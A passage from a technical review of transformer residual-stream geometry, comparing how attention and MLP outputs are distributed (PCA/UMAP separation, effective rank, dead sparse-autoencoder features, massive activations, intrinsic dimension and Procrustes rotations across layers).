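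Ning and colleagues conclude that the pattern is high-dimensional, while Yedidia found 90% of the variance in three dimensions. Both can be right, because a smooth curve can leave visible traces along many directions that contain little of its variance.

Song and Zhong offer a more careful measurement. They split the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

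Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $\text{pos}_t$ is the average for position $t$ minus $\mu$, $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average for text $c$ minus $\mu$, and $\text{resid}_{c,t}$ is the remainder. In GPT-2, they estimate that the position part occupies about 11 dimensions, averaged over the layers.

Song and Zhong also explain why a spiral is a natural shape for position vectors. They prove that if the dot product of two position vectors changes smoothly with the positions, a few slow cosine waves can approximate all the dot products. Vectors built from a few such waves trace a curve in a few dimensions, so the helix may arise simply because nearby positions have similar vectors. This smoothness seems to come from the training data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on addition problems instead of language, the ten lowest frequencies explained only about half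 of the pattern, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2.

LLaMA's plots look different, with the early positions forming a long tail that leads into a dense cloud of later ones. The pattern disappears after the first few principal directions, and Ning and colleagues suggest that it may be low-dimensional. Song and Zhong's figures for the closely related Llama 2 point instead to a position part that is small. On the same collection of web text, the position part has a similar estimated rank in both models, about 9 in Llama 2 and 11 in GPT-2, but its size relative to the centred vectors is 0.14 in Llama 2 and 0.84 in GPT-2.

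So the position pattern in LLaMA may be mainly weak. Averaging over 64 texts reduces the noise from random variation between them by a factor of 8, but the remaining noise could still hide the fainter parts of a weak pattern. Song and Zhong used about 6,400 texts, which reduces the noise by a factor of 80.

The cause of the pattern is also unclear. The rotations LLaMA uses to encode position could produce it, or attention outputs could become more alike because later tokens have more preceding text to average over. Ning and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their plots.

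### Attention and MLP outputs fall in separate regions

The main finding is that the pre-add attention and MLP outputs of the middle blocks occupy separate regions in the PCA plots of both models, averaged over texts. They remain separate when Ning and colleagues scale every vector to length one, so a difference in length does not explain the separation. It also appears with UMAP, a plotting method that works very differently from PCA.

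McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, designed the method to preserve neighbourhoods. UMAP first finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space and links them with weights that fall off with distance:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\Big(-\frac{d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour, which therefore gets a weight of 1. The number $\sigma_i$ adjusts for how crowded the neighbourhood is. UMAP then places the points in two dimensions, pulling linked points together and pushing others apart until the links in the plot match the original ones as closely as it can.

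Ning and colleagues measured distance by cosine similarity, which does not depend on vector length. They fitted UMAP to a random sample of 100,000 outputs and plotted a different 500,000, this time without averaging.

A UMAP plot is reliable mainly for showing which points are neighbours. If two groups have no links between them in the neighbour graph, nothing in the graph determines how far apart they should be. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) explains that UMAP can then also lose the order in which several clusters were arranged. UMAP's adjustment for crowding can make a tight cluster and a loose one look equally large. McInnes and colleagues warn that the method can find structure in noise. Its axes, unlike those of PCA, do not correspond to directions in the original space.

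The result can also depend on where the points start. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (2025) reports that clusters often fail to form when the starting positions are random.

After a reviewer asked about stability, Ning and colleagues added an appendix to the version on the ICLR 2026 conference blog. The separation appeared in every run. The LLaMA plots were less stable in other ways, because a few distant outliers sometimes squeezed the other points into a small area. A full day of adjusting the settings did not fix the problem.

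Two of these outliers show that closeness in a UMAP plot can be misleading. One was an MLP output at a full stop in a recipe, and the other was an attention output at a vertical bar in a different text. They lay almost on top of each other in the plot, but their cosine similarity was about 0.08, so they were nearly perpendicular in the original space.

### A difference in means could explain the separation

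Suppose each sublayer's output is a constant vector plus a part that varies from token to token. If the constants differ, attention and MLP outputs can form separate clusters even when they vary along exactly the same directions.

It helps to see how this happens in PCA. Let the attention outputs have a mean of 3 along one axis and the MLP outputs a mean of 3 along another, with equal numbers of each. Let both vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 dimensions. Uncentred PCA ranks directions by their average squared value. Along each of the two special axes this is

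$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 3^2 = 5.5$$

and along any direction perpendicular to both it is 1. The first two principal directions therefore span the two means, and the plot shows two clouds whose centres are 4.2 standard deviations apart. Yet the two groups vary identically in all 100 dimensions.

Ordinary centring would not solve this, because it subtracts the same mean from every point and leaves the difference between the groups intact. Removing that difference requires subtracting each group's own mean from its points.

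Averaging over texts exaggerates the separation. With 128 texts, it shrinks variation that is independent between texts by a factor of $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11, but leaves a difference in means unchanged. Suppose the means differ by half a standard deviation. Individual tokens would overlap so much that the best dividing line would put about 40% of them on the wrong side. After averaging, the means would be 5.7 standard deviations apart, and the line would misplace only about 0.2% of the points. With LLaMA's 64 texts, the means would be 4 standard deviations apart, and the line would misplace about 2%.

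The UMAP plots use individual tokens, so averaging cannot have created their separation, but a constant vector shared by all outputs of the same type could have. Suppose the varying part of each output is twice as long as the constant part, and the constants for attention and MLP outputs are perpendicular. Two attention outputs would then have an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, while an attention output and an MLP output would average 0. If the varying parts spread evenly over 512 dimensions, these similarities would vary by chance by only about 0.04. Almost all of a token's nearest neighbours would then come from its own group, and UMAP would draw two clusters. Real outputs don't vary this evenly, so the effect could be weaker, but the constant part could also be larger.

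There is good reason to think such constants exist. GPT-2's MLPs include one by design, the vector $b_2$ in the MLP formula. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the few tokens with enormous coordinates, and that the vector it adds from them is nearly identical at every position and very similar across different inputs. The attention layer in effect adds a constant, although its design doesn't require one.

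Separate clouds can appear without any training. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) randomly initialised a network 25 times and gave every copy the same data. Each copy's outputs formed a distinct cluster under both UMAP and PCA. Untrained networks often map all their inputs to similar directions. In one randomly initialised image network, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The shared direction depends on the random weights, so different weights produce different clusters.

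Attention and MLP layers also have different weights, so a similar effect could separate their outputs before training. The comparison isn't exact, because Liang and colleagues studied the outputs of whole networks, not sublayers within one. Training can also create a separation. Liang and colleagues used their result to help explain why models that process both images and text keep the two in separate regions. But *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) found that this gap emerges even when training starts without one, and concluded that the initial clusters cannot be its main cause.

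If constants explain the separation between attention and MLP outputs, the separation does not show that the two kinds of layer write different features, because a vector that is the same for every token carries no information about the text. The outputs still lie in different regions, though, and the constants may matter to how the model works.

### Measurements that could settle the question

Ning and colleagues judged the separation by eye and reported no statistic for it. They also did not plot an untrained model for comparison or intervene on the outputs to see whether predictions change. They used only GPT-2 (2019) and LLaMA-7B (2023), so the result may not carry over to newer designs.

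The simplest improvement would be to subtract each sublayer's average output and repeat the plots. If the two groups then mix, differences in average output probably explain the original separation. If they remain apart, their variation around those averages must differ too.

One can also measure that variation without a plot. Let $\Sigma_M$ be the covariance matrix of the MLP outputs, and let $P_A$ be the projection onto the $k$ directions along which the attention outputs vary most. The share of the MLP outputs' variance that lies in those directions is

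$$\frac{\text{tr}(P_A \Sigma_M)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_M)}$$

In a stream of $d$ dimensions, a random set of $k$ directions would capture $k/d$ of the variance on average. The best possible set would be the $k$ directions along which the MLP outputs themselves vary most. A result near the random figure would mean that attention and MLP outputs vary in largely different directions, and a result near the best possible figure would mean that they share them. (Effective rank, by contrast, measures only how many directions each kind of output uses.)

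Any two sublayers probably differ somewhat, so the comparison should also include attention layers from different blocks. GPT-2's seven middle blocks contain 14 sublayers, and there are 1,716 ways to split these into two groups of seven. If the split into attention and MLP separates the outputs better than all the others, the separation is unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the measurement on the same models with random weights would show how much of the difference comes from training.

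*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in a small modular arithmetic model with a 128-dimensional stream. It scores the overlap of two subspaces from 0, when they are perpendicular, to 1, when they coincide. The 11 main directions the attention layer writes to and the 11 the MLP reads from score 0.92. The MLP's reading and writing directions score only 0.33, not far above the roughly 0.25 expected for random subspaces. These scores come from the weight matrices, so a constant offset in the activations cannot produce them. The overlap between attention and MLP was equally high in training runs where the model never learned to generalise, so it is not a sign of successful learning.

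To test whether the model's predictions depend on the difference, researchers have to change the sublayers' outputs, because plots and overlap scores can't show this. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how a model assembles a word from two tokens, does this by replacing a sublayer's output in one run with the corresponding output from another. For pairs of words with the same first token, the information that decided whether the model reconstructed the word was in the MLP's output. Replacing that output closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful reconstruction, while replacing the attention output closed just 1%.

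The same approach could test the constant vectors directly. One test would replace every output of a sublayer with its average, which keeps the constant and removes everything specific to the text. Another would subtract the average from each output, leaving only the variation. Comparing how much each change harms the predictions would show whether the model depends on the constants that may separate the two clouds.

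## Measuring what attention and MLP layers each write

The plots of Ning and colleagues do not show whether the outputs differ in their constant vectors or in how they vary. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting each layer's average output before measuring. They found that attention outputs vary along fewer directions than MLP outputs, with an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs. Other measurements show that attention raises the rank of the residual stream within a prompt, even though its lower-rank outputs seem to fit the theorem that attention alone makes all tokens identical.

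### How many directions each layer uses

Wang and colleagues collected 10 million vectors of each type from several models, including GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They left out the rare, extremely long vectors, which could have dominated the result, and computed the effective rank from the unsquared singular values.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, attention outputs have an effective rank of about 2,500. The standard deviation of this figure across five separate samples of 10 million tokens was 0.4. The stream after the same layer has an effective rank of about 3,600, or 88% of the maximum.

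The paper's description of attention outputs as "confined" to a low-dimensional subspace is too strong. Singular values that decline exponentially to about 1.5% of the largest would also give an effective rank of 60%, with no sharp cutoff between used and unused directions. In the Llama layer, about 75% of the singular values for attention exceed 1% of the largest, compared with all of them for the MLP. If effective rank were computed from squared singular values, the same exponential decline would give about 32%. The difference between attention and MLP outputs is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

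Directions with little variance could still matter to the model's predictions, so Wang and colleagues also tested how many directions the model needs. They kept only the $n$ strongest directions of a layer's output and measured the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The share of the loss recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_n}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

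where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the whole output. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% takes 39.1% of the dimensions for attention, 95.3% for the MLP and 96.9% for the stream.

Each share is relative to the damage done by removing that output. Replacing the whole stream with zeros should do far more damage than removing one attention update, so the last 1% is probably a larger error for the stream. Even with this more lenient standard, the stream needs more than twice as many dimensions as attention.

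The gap between attention and MLP outputs appears in several models, but the 90% figure does not always hold. The table gives effective ranks in their middle layers, with percentages of the stream's dimension.

| Model and text | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
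| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
| Qwen3-8B, computer code | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

Attention outputs rank 14 to 29 percentage points below MLP outputs in every row. The stream is less consistent, and in two of the Qwen3 rows it ranks below the attention outputs. A few very strong directions in the stream could explain this, since they would take up a large share of the total.

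These figures also limit what we can conclude from the separate regions in Ning and colleagues' plots. Two subspaces that fill 60% and 90% of a space must share at least 50% of its dimensions. This calculation is rough because effective rank does not define exact subspaces, but it makes it unlikely that attention and MLP outputs vary along entirely different directions. Most of their variance may still lie in different directions.

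### The role of the attention output matrix

In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 32 attention heads of 128 dimensions, which together are enough to write to the whole residual stream, as in GPT-2. But the heads don't use the stream evenly. To find out why, Wang and colleagues separated the contribution of the heads from that of the output matrix.

Let $z$ list the averaged values of all the heads at one token, and let $W_O$ hold the heads' output matrices side by side, so that the layer's update is $W_O z$. Along a direction $e$ of length one in the stream, the variance of the update is

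$$\text{Var}(e \cdot W_O z) = \lVert v \rVert^2 \; \text{Var}\Big(\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \cdot z\Big), \qquad v = W_O^\top e$$

The factor $\lVert v \rVert^2$ measures how much the output matrix amplifies or shrinks this direction, and the other factor measures how much the heads vary along the matching direction. If the heads vary with a standard deviation of 1 but the matrix shrinks the direction by a factor of 50, the update varies with a standard deviation of 0.02.

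Along the strongest directions, variation in the update mostly follows variation in the heads. Along the weakest directions, the decline in variation comes mainly from the output matrix. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads' output subspaces overlap. The 32 heads can cover all 4,096 dimensions only if none of them writes to a direction that the others already cover.

Attention outputs have a much lower rank than MLP outputs even in GPT-2, where each head has its own keys and values. Many recent models save memory by sharing keys and values among several heads. This sharing could make the heads' outputs redundant, so it is another possible cause of the low rank, but it can't explain the result in GPT-2.

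Part of the gap may come from the shapes of the matrices. If the heads' outputs varied equally in all directions and $W_O$ were a large random square matrix, the attention update would have an effective rank of about 80% of the maximum, because a random square matrix shrinks some directions almost to nothing. The MLP's output matrix starts from a space about four times as large as the stream, and a random matrix of that shape would give about 97%. This baseline therefore produces a gap of about 17 percentage points without any training. Real activations do not vary equally in all directions, so measuring the same models with random weights would better show how much training contributes.

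*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low rank inside the attention layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It uses the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the earlier example of one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, where the effective rank was 88 or 20, the stable rank is 1.99. A low stable rank therefore mainly indicates that one direction dominates. The paper also measured queries, keys and values rather than the layer's output, so it only weakly supports Wang and colleagues' finding.

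### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

The low rank of attention outputs makes it harder to find features in them with an SAE. Many features in an SAE's dictionary are dead, which here means they never activate over 10 million tokens. Wang and colleagues examined published SAEs for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found many more dead features where the effective rank was low. They then trained their own SAEs on three layers. The table shows the results for dictionaries of 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

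| Layer | Attention: effective rank | Attention: dead features | Stream: effective rank | Stream: dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 90.3% | 89% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 61% | 79.9% | 88% | 45.7% |
| 23 | 65% | 70.5% | 89% | 0.3% |

Attention has more dead features in every layer, but effective rank cannot be the only cause. The residual stream has nearly the same effective rank in layers 15 and 23, yet almost half of the features are dead in one layer and almost none in the other.

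A TopK SAE trains mainly the features that are among the $k$ strongest on some token. A feature that starts out mostly outside the subspace in which activations vary will respond weakly, so it may never reach the top $k$ and never be trained. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions all have nearly the same share of their length inside any given large subspace, so no feature starts at much of a disadvantage. The differences probably grow during training, as some features align with the data and the others can no longer reach the top $k$. Wang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they mention competition between features as one possibility.

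They showed that the starting directions matter. Starting every feature within the 768 strongest directions of the layer 15 attention outputs, with 50 features active at a time, reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. Starting the features in random subspaces made the results worse. In a dictionary of about a million features, the same method combined with a different optimiser reduced the share of dead features from 87% to less than 1%.

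However, when features started in ordinary random directions and a standard extra loss term trained the inactive ones, only about 55 features in layer 15 were dead. Low rank therefore seems to cause dead features only with certain training methods.

The number of live features is also a poor guide to how many features an attention layer writes. In layer 15, the better starting directions nearly doubled the number of live features, from about 16,600 to 32,764, but reconstruction error fell only from 0.334 to 0.317. The extra features probably split much of the same information more finely.

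### What each sublayer does to the stream within one prompt

In a corpus of 10 million tokens, token vectors vary both between texts and within each text. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* measures only the variation within a text. For each multiple-choice prompt, it subtracts the average of the prompt's token vectors from each one and computes how strongly each pair of tokens varies together. The paper calls the resulting table a token covariance map, and its effective rank measures how many directions the prompt's tokens occupy.

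In the 14 models studied, this rank falls to a minimum at an intermediate layer, the bottleneck, and then rises again. To separate the contributions of attention and the MLP at the bottleneck, the paper measured the stream before attention, after attention and after the MLP in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The measurements used 240 questions in three sets.

On average, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 10.6%) and the MLP lowered it by 6.6% (1.7% to 12.9%). The intervals are wide, but each change was in the same direction in all six combinations of model and question set. With these averages, a prompt that enters the block with an effective rank of 50 would have 52.7 after attention and 49.2 after the MLP.

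The net change is small partly because the measurements come from near a minimum in rank. Rank falls just before a minimum and rises just after it, so the effects of the two sublayers should nearly cancel there. These effects may not have the same signs in other layers.

The decrease in effective rank from the MLP could also come from a few tokens with very long vectors. Effective rank in this paper depends on squared lengths, so a single long vector has a large effect. If 100 tokens vary in 100 perpendicular directions and one token's vector becomes ten times as long, the effective rank falls from 100 to about 20. Trained models do have very long vectors, especially at the first position. An MLP that lengthens one of them would lower the effective rank without making the other tokens any more alike.

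*How Language Models Compress and Compare* also measures the ratio of the covariance between different answer options to the covariance within each option. Attention lowered this ratio by 4.0%, and the MLP raised it by 2.5%. Only attention can move information from one option to another, but an MLP can strengthen a property that tokens in different options already share, which makes them vary together more strongly.

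The width of the attention heads also affects the rank of the stream. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models with 600 million parameters that differed only in how they divided some of their attention layers into heads. Those layers had 16 heads of 128 dimensions, 8 of 256 or 4 of 512. On prompts of about 32,000 tokens, the models with wider heads generally had a higher effective rank in layers 7 to 19.

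All three versions have 2,048 head dimensions per layer, so they could write to the same number of directions, and the difference in rank must come from how they use them. The difference was already present before Tokui and colleagues trained the models on long texts, and it persisted when they froze the attention matrices during that training. Their measurements do not show whether the extra rank comes directly from attention updates or from MLPs and embeddings that developed differently alongside them.

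### How each module changes the similarity between tokens

Comparing tokens' vectors before and after a module shows more directly whether it makes the tokens alike. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* to explain how some models track word order with little explicit information about position. Their main model has 350 million parameters and alternates between two kinds of attention. In half the layers, each token attends only to the latest 128 tokens, and rotations encode position as in LLaMA. In the other half, each token attends to the whole preceding text, with no position encoding ("NoPE").

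Let $c(d)$ be the average cosine similarity between vectors $d$ positions apart. Dawes and colleagues tracked $c(4096)$, the similarity between distant tokens, and the gap $c(1) - c(4096)$, which measures how much more similar neighbouring tokens are. They compared each sublayer's output with its normalised input, then measured the effect of adding that output to the residual stream.

Windowed attention increased the gap more than any other module and made distant tokens less similar. Attention over the whole text also increased the gap, but much less. MLPs reduced the gap and made distant tokens more similar, as did adding an update to the stream. Normalisation, including its learned weights, did the opposite. Over a whole block, these changes largely cancelled out.

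Some of the MLP's effect occurs even without training. Dawes and colleagues derive how a very wide MLP with random weights changes the cosine similarity $p$ of two inputs. If the nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, the result is

$$k(p) = \frac{\sqrt{1 - p^2} + p\,(\pi - \arccos p)}{\pi}$$

Perpendicular inputs ($p = 0$) produce outputs with a cosine similarity of 0.32, and inputs with a similarity of 0.5 produce outputs with a similarity of 0.61. Both pairs become more similar, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.29. This happens because the neurons' activations are never negative, which gives all the outputs a shared average vector. This shared vector is another possible source of the constant vectors that could separate the clusters in Ning and colleagues' plots. Such constants affect cosine similarity but not the effective ranks above, which are computed after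 subtracting the average.

Windowed attention increases the gap because neighbouring tokens attend to almost the same text. In an untrained model, the attention weights are nearly equal, so each output is roughly the average of the values in its window. With a window of 128 tokens, adjacent outputs share 127 of their 128 terms, and outputs at least 128 positions apart share none. If the values themselves are unrelated, the expected similarity falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 across the window:

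$$c(d) \approx 1 - \frac{d}{w} \quad \text{for } d \le w$$

Before training, an attention layer that covers the whole text roughly averages the values of all tokens so far. At position 1,000, the average includes about 1,000 values, 99% of which also enter the average ten positions earlier. Dawes and colleagues confirmed that an untrained layer's outputs become nearly identical at most distances between tokens as the text gets longer. After training, the same kind of layer slightly increases the gap between near and distant tokens. Training therefore offsets much of this averaging effect, although the measurements cover only one family of models.

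### Why attention can raise the rank despite the collapse theorem

Dong and colleagues' theorem applies to attention whose output replaces the token vectors. In an ordinary transformer, attention adds its output to those vectors, so the theorem does not predict that an attention layer will lower the stream's rank.

Wang and colleagues found that attention updates have low effective rank across a corpus, but their rank within a single prompt can be very different. If an attention layer added the same vector at every position of a prompt, and a different vector for each prompt, its updates could span the whole space across a corpus but would add nothing to the differences between tokens within any prompt.

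Even within a prompt, an update that varies along few directions can raise the effective rank of the stream, depending on where it adds variation. Take a prompt whose token vectors vary along two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, and suppose each update varies independently of the stream, so the variances add. The effective ranks below use variances as weights, as in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*.

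| Update | Variances of the stream afterwards | Effective rank of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 and 1 | 1.38 |
| Variance of 3 along the weaker direction only | 9 and 4 | 1.85 |
| Variances of 9 and 0.5 along the two directions | 18 and 1.5 | 1.31 |

The update along a single direction raises the stream's rank because it makes the variation more even across directions. The update along both directions lowers the rank because it strengthens the direction that already dominates. Attention and MLP layers may have similar effects at the bottleneck, with attention adding variation where the stream has little and the MLP reinforcing the stream's strongest directions. Testing this would require measuring the updates and the stream on the same prompts. Wang and colleagues measured updates across a corpus, while *How Language Models Compress and Compare* measured only the stream within prompts.

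### Which directions attention writes and the MLP reads

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* compares the weight matrices of a small model to identify which directions its layers use, not just how many. The model learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Such models often show grokking, which means they begin to solve new problems long after memorising the training examples.

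The model has a single block with four attention heads and no normalisation. It receives the two numbers and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It represents numbers mainly as waves of about five frequencies. Each frequency needs two directions, one for a cosine and one for a sine, so the paper compares 11-dimensional subspaces, with ten dimensions for the waves and one for a constant.

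The overlap scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are averages over the 14 training runs in which the model learned to generalise.

| Directions compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Written by attention and read by the MLP | 0.92 |
| Written by the MLP and read by the output matrix | 0.89 |
| Read by the MLP and written by the MLP | 0.33 |
| Read by the MLP and used for the five frequencies in the embedding | 0.25 |
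| Random subspaces | 0.25 |

Information about the numbers changes direction twice in the model. The attention layer reads it from the embedding and writes it in largely unrelated directions, which the MLP reads. The MLP then writes its result in another set of directions, which the output matrix reads. A probe trained to find the numbers in the embedding would therefore probably fail after the attention layer, even though the information is still there.

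Attention and the MLP match closely mostly because of the task. The equals sign is the same in every problem, so its embedding contains no information about the two numbers. The MLP can get that information only from attention, which would explain why the overlap is also high (0.84 to 0.95) in runs that never generalise. The output matrix likewise depends on the MLP for any nonlinear combination of attention's output. In a language model with dozens of blocks, an MLP can read from the token's own embedding and from every earlier layer, and many later layers can read what it writes, so there is less reason to expect any one pair of layers to match so closely.

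The small model's solution also needs only about a tenth of the stream's dimensions, and training used strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step and so removes directions the model does not use. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues needed 95.3% of the dimensions of the MLP's output to recover 99% of the loss. Subspaces that large overlap almost completely whatever the layers do, so we would learn little about a language model from the same score. It would be more useful to test whether a later layer responds more strongly to an earlier layer's actual updates than to random vectors of the same length.

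## Measuring the whole residual stream from layer to layer

As layers add their updates to the residual stream, its vectors get longer, their directions become more or less alike, and they change more in some layers than in others. Researchers have measured each of these properties, often to divide the network into stages. The measurements broadly show that the stream changes most near the two ends of the network, but the boundaries in the middle fall at different depths depending on the measure.

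### Length

The length, or norm, of the stream's vectors generally grows with depth. Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner reported in 2023 that the growth in GPT-2 models is roughly exponential. They suggested that it is easier for a model to make old content relatively small by adding longer updates than to erase that content.

The stream grows exponentially only if its updates get longer as it does. If every update is perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long, each one multiplies the stream's length by $\sqrt{1 + 0.3^2} \approx 1.044$ and turns it by about 17 degrees, at any depth. If the updates were perpendicular but constant in length, the stream's length would grow only as the square root of the number of updates.

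In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) measured both the stream and its updates in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of 1,000 text samples. The updates got longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the network. The cosine similarity between successive states also rose, so late updates changed the stream's direction less than early ones, even though they were longer. At the same depth, MLP updates were longer than attention updates and changed the stream's direction more.

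Average lengths can mislead when a few tokens, such as the first, have the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest coordinate is about 2,600 and the median size is 0.2. If the other 4,095 coordinates each had the median size, their combined length would be 13. If one token in a text of 128 tokens has such a large coordinate and the rest have a length of 13, the average length is 33, while the median is 13.

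Sun and colleagues found that massive activations appear abruptly in an early block, keep nearly the same value through the middle of the network and shrink in the last blocks. A plot of average length can therefore show an early jump and a late drop that ordinary tokens do not share.

The leading explanations of massive activations involve attention. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so the head must put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. It can do this with little effect on its output by attending to a token with a distinctive key and a small value vector. Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every head, which served the same purpose, and massive activations did not form. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that heads stopped concentrating on the first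 token when their weights no longer had to sum to one. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this concentration is useful because it limits how much attention mixes the tokens, and so counteracts the kind of collapse Dong and colleagues described.

### Spread and dimension

Anisotropy is the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity between vectors from different texts, which is close to 0 if the directions are evenly spread and 1 if they are all the same. In *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) found positive averages in all six models they studied, but how the average varied with depth differed between models.

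A constant vector could explain the separate clusters in Ning and colleagues' plots, and it is also enough to produce anisotropy. If each state is the sum of a shared vector and a part of the same length that is perpendicular to it and unrelated to the other states' parts, any two states have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Subtracting the average state brings the similarity down to about 0. High anisotropy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the states vary along few directions.

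Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the cloud of states locally, even if the cloud is curved. GPT-2's position vectors show how this differs from effective rank. They lie along a helix, which extends in three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number locates any point on it.

One common estimator uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional cloud of even density, the number of points within a radius $r$ grows as $r^d$. When $d$ is large, a slightly larger radius takes in many more points, so the second neighbour is barely further away than the first. If $\mu$ is the ratio of the two distances, then

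$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}, \qquad \text{so the average of } \log \mu \text{ is } \frac{1}{d}$$

An average of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20. The estimate can be wrong if the density changes over short distances, if noise dominates at the scale of the nearest neighbours, or if the sample contains near-copies of the same text. It also tends to be too low when there are few points and the true dimension is high.

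In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues found that in protein and image models, intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers and then falls. Cheng and colleagues (2025) reported a similar peak in the early to middle layers of language models. The peak shrank when they shuffled the words in the text, which suggests that it reflects language processing and not only the variety of words.

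These dimensions are far smaller than effective ranks. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) cites estimates of around 10 for OPT models with both 1,024-dimensional and 4,096-dimensional streams. Wang and colleagues measured effective ranks in the thousands for a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream. A strongly curved surface can produce both results.

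Some studies instead use the participation ratio, another linear count of directions. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For the earlier example of one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the participation ratio is 3.9, compared with effective ranks of 88 and 20. It is much more sensitive to a few dominant directions, so an apparent drop in dimension can mean only that one direction has grown.

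### Splitting a transition into rotation and remainder

*An Analysis of Residual-Stream Geometry Across Transformer Depth* (Bhattacharya and Kolli, 2026) measures the relative distance that states move from one layer to the next and splits each transition into a rotation and a non-rigid remainder. It uses orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which finds the single rotation that best maps one set of points onto another.

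Let the rows of $X$ be the states of many tokens at one layer, and the rows of $Y$ the states of the same tokens at the next. Researchers normally subtract the average from each set. The method then finds the orthogonal matrix $R$ (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that minimises $\lVert XR - Y \rVert_F$, the square root of the summed squared errors. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

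$$X^\top Y = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top$$

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) points out that the method needs paired points and spaces of equal dimension. Consecutive transformer layers provide both, because every token has one state per layer and the residual stream has the same width at every layer.

Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that all the tokens share, which differs from the turn of an individual vector. If every token receives an unrelated perpendicular update half as long as its own vector, each vector turns by 27 degrees, but in a different direction. With enough tokens, no rotation of the whole cloud fits better than leaving it alone, so the analysis finds no rotation and the updates all go into the remainder. If the entire cloud instead turned by 27 degrees as one rigid body, the remainder would be zero.

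Small samples can produce a close fit by chance. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and a rotation can map any 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length exactly onto any other 100 such vectors. Very long vectors also distort the result, because the method minimises squared errors.

Bhattacharya and Kolli applied this analysis to six instruction-tuned models as they wrote code or translated. The states typically moved further in the early and late layers than in the middle third. The amount of rotation was nearly constant across depth, while the remainder varied and peaked at the final transition. This suggests that the larger movements at the end come mainly from changes other than a rotation shared across tokens. The profiles differed between models but hardly changed with the task, although translation into languages other than English produced a larger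 distance and remainder in the final layer. They present these profiles as descriptions, not as measures of how much work a layer does.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) shows that the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is a poor predictor of how much removing the layer hurts performance.

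In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) applied the method over longer spans. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 Small and averaged the results over the five that reached usable quality.

| | Layers 1 to 6 | Layers 8 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the change that one rotation explains | 33% | 38% |
| Share of the later state that is new content | 81% | 64% |
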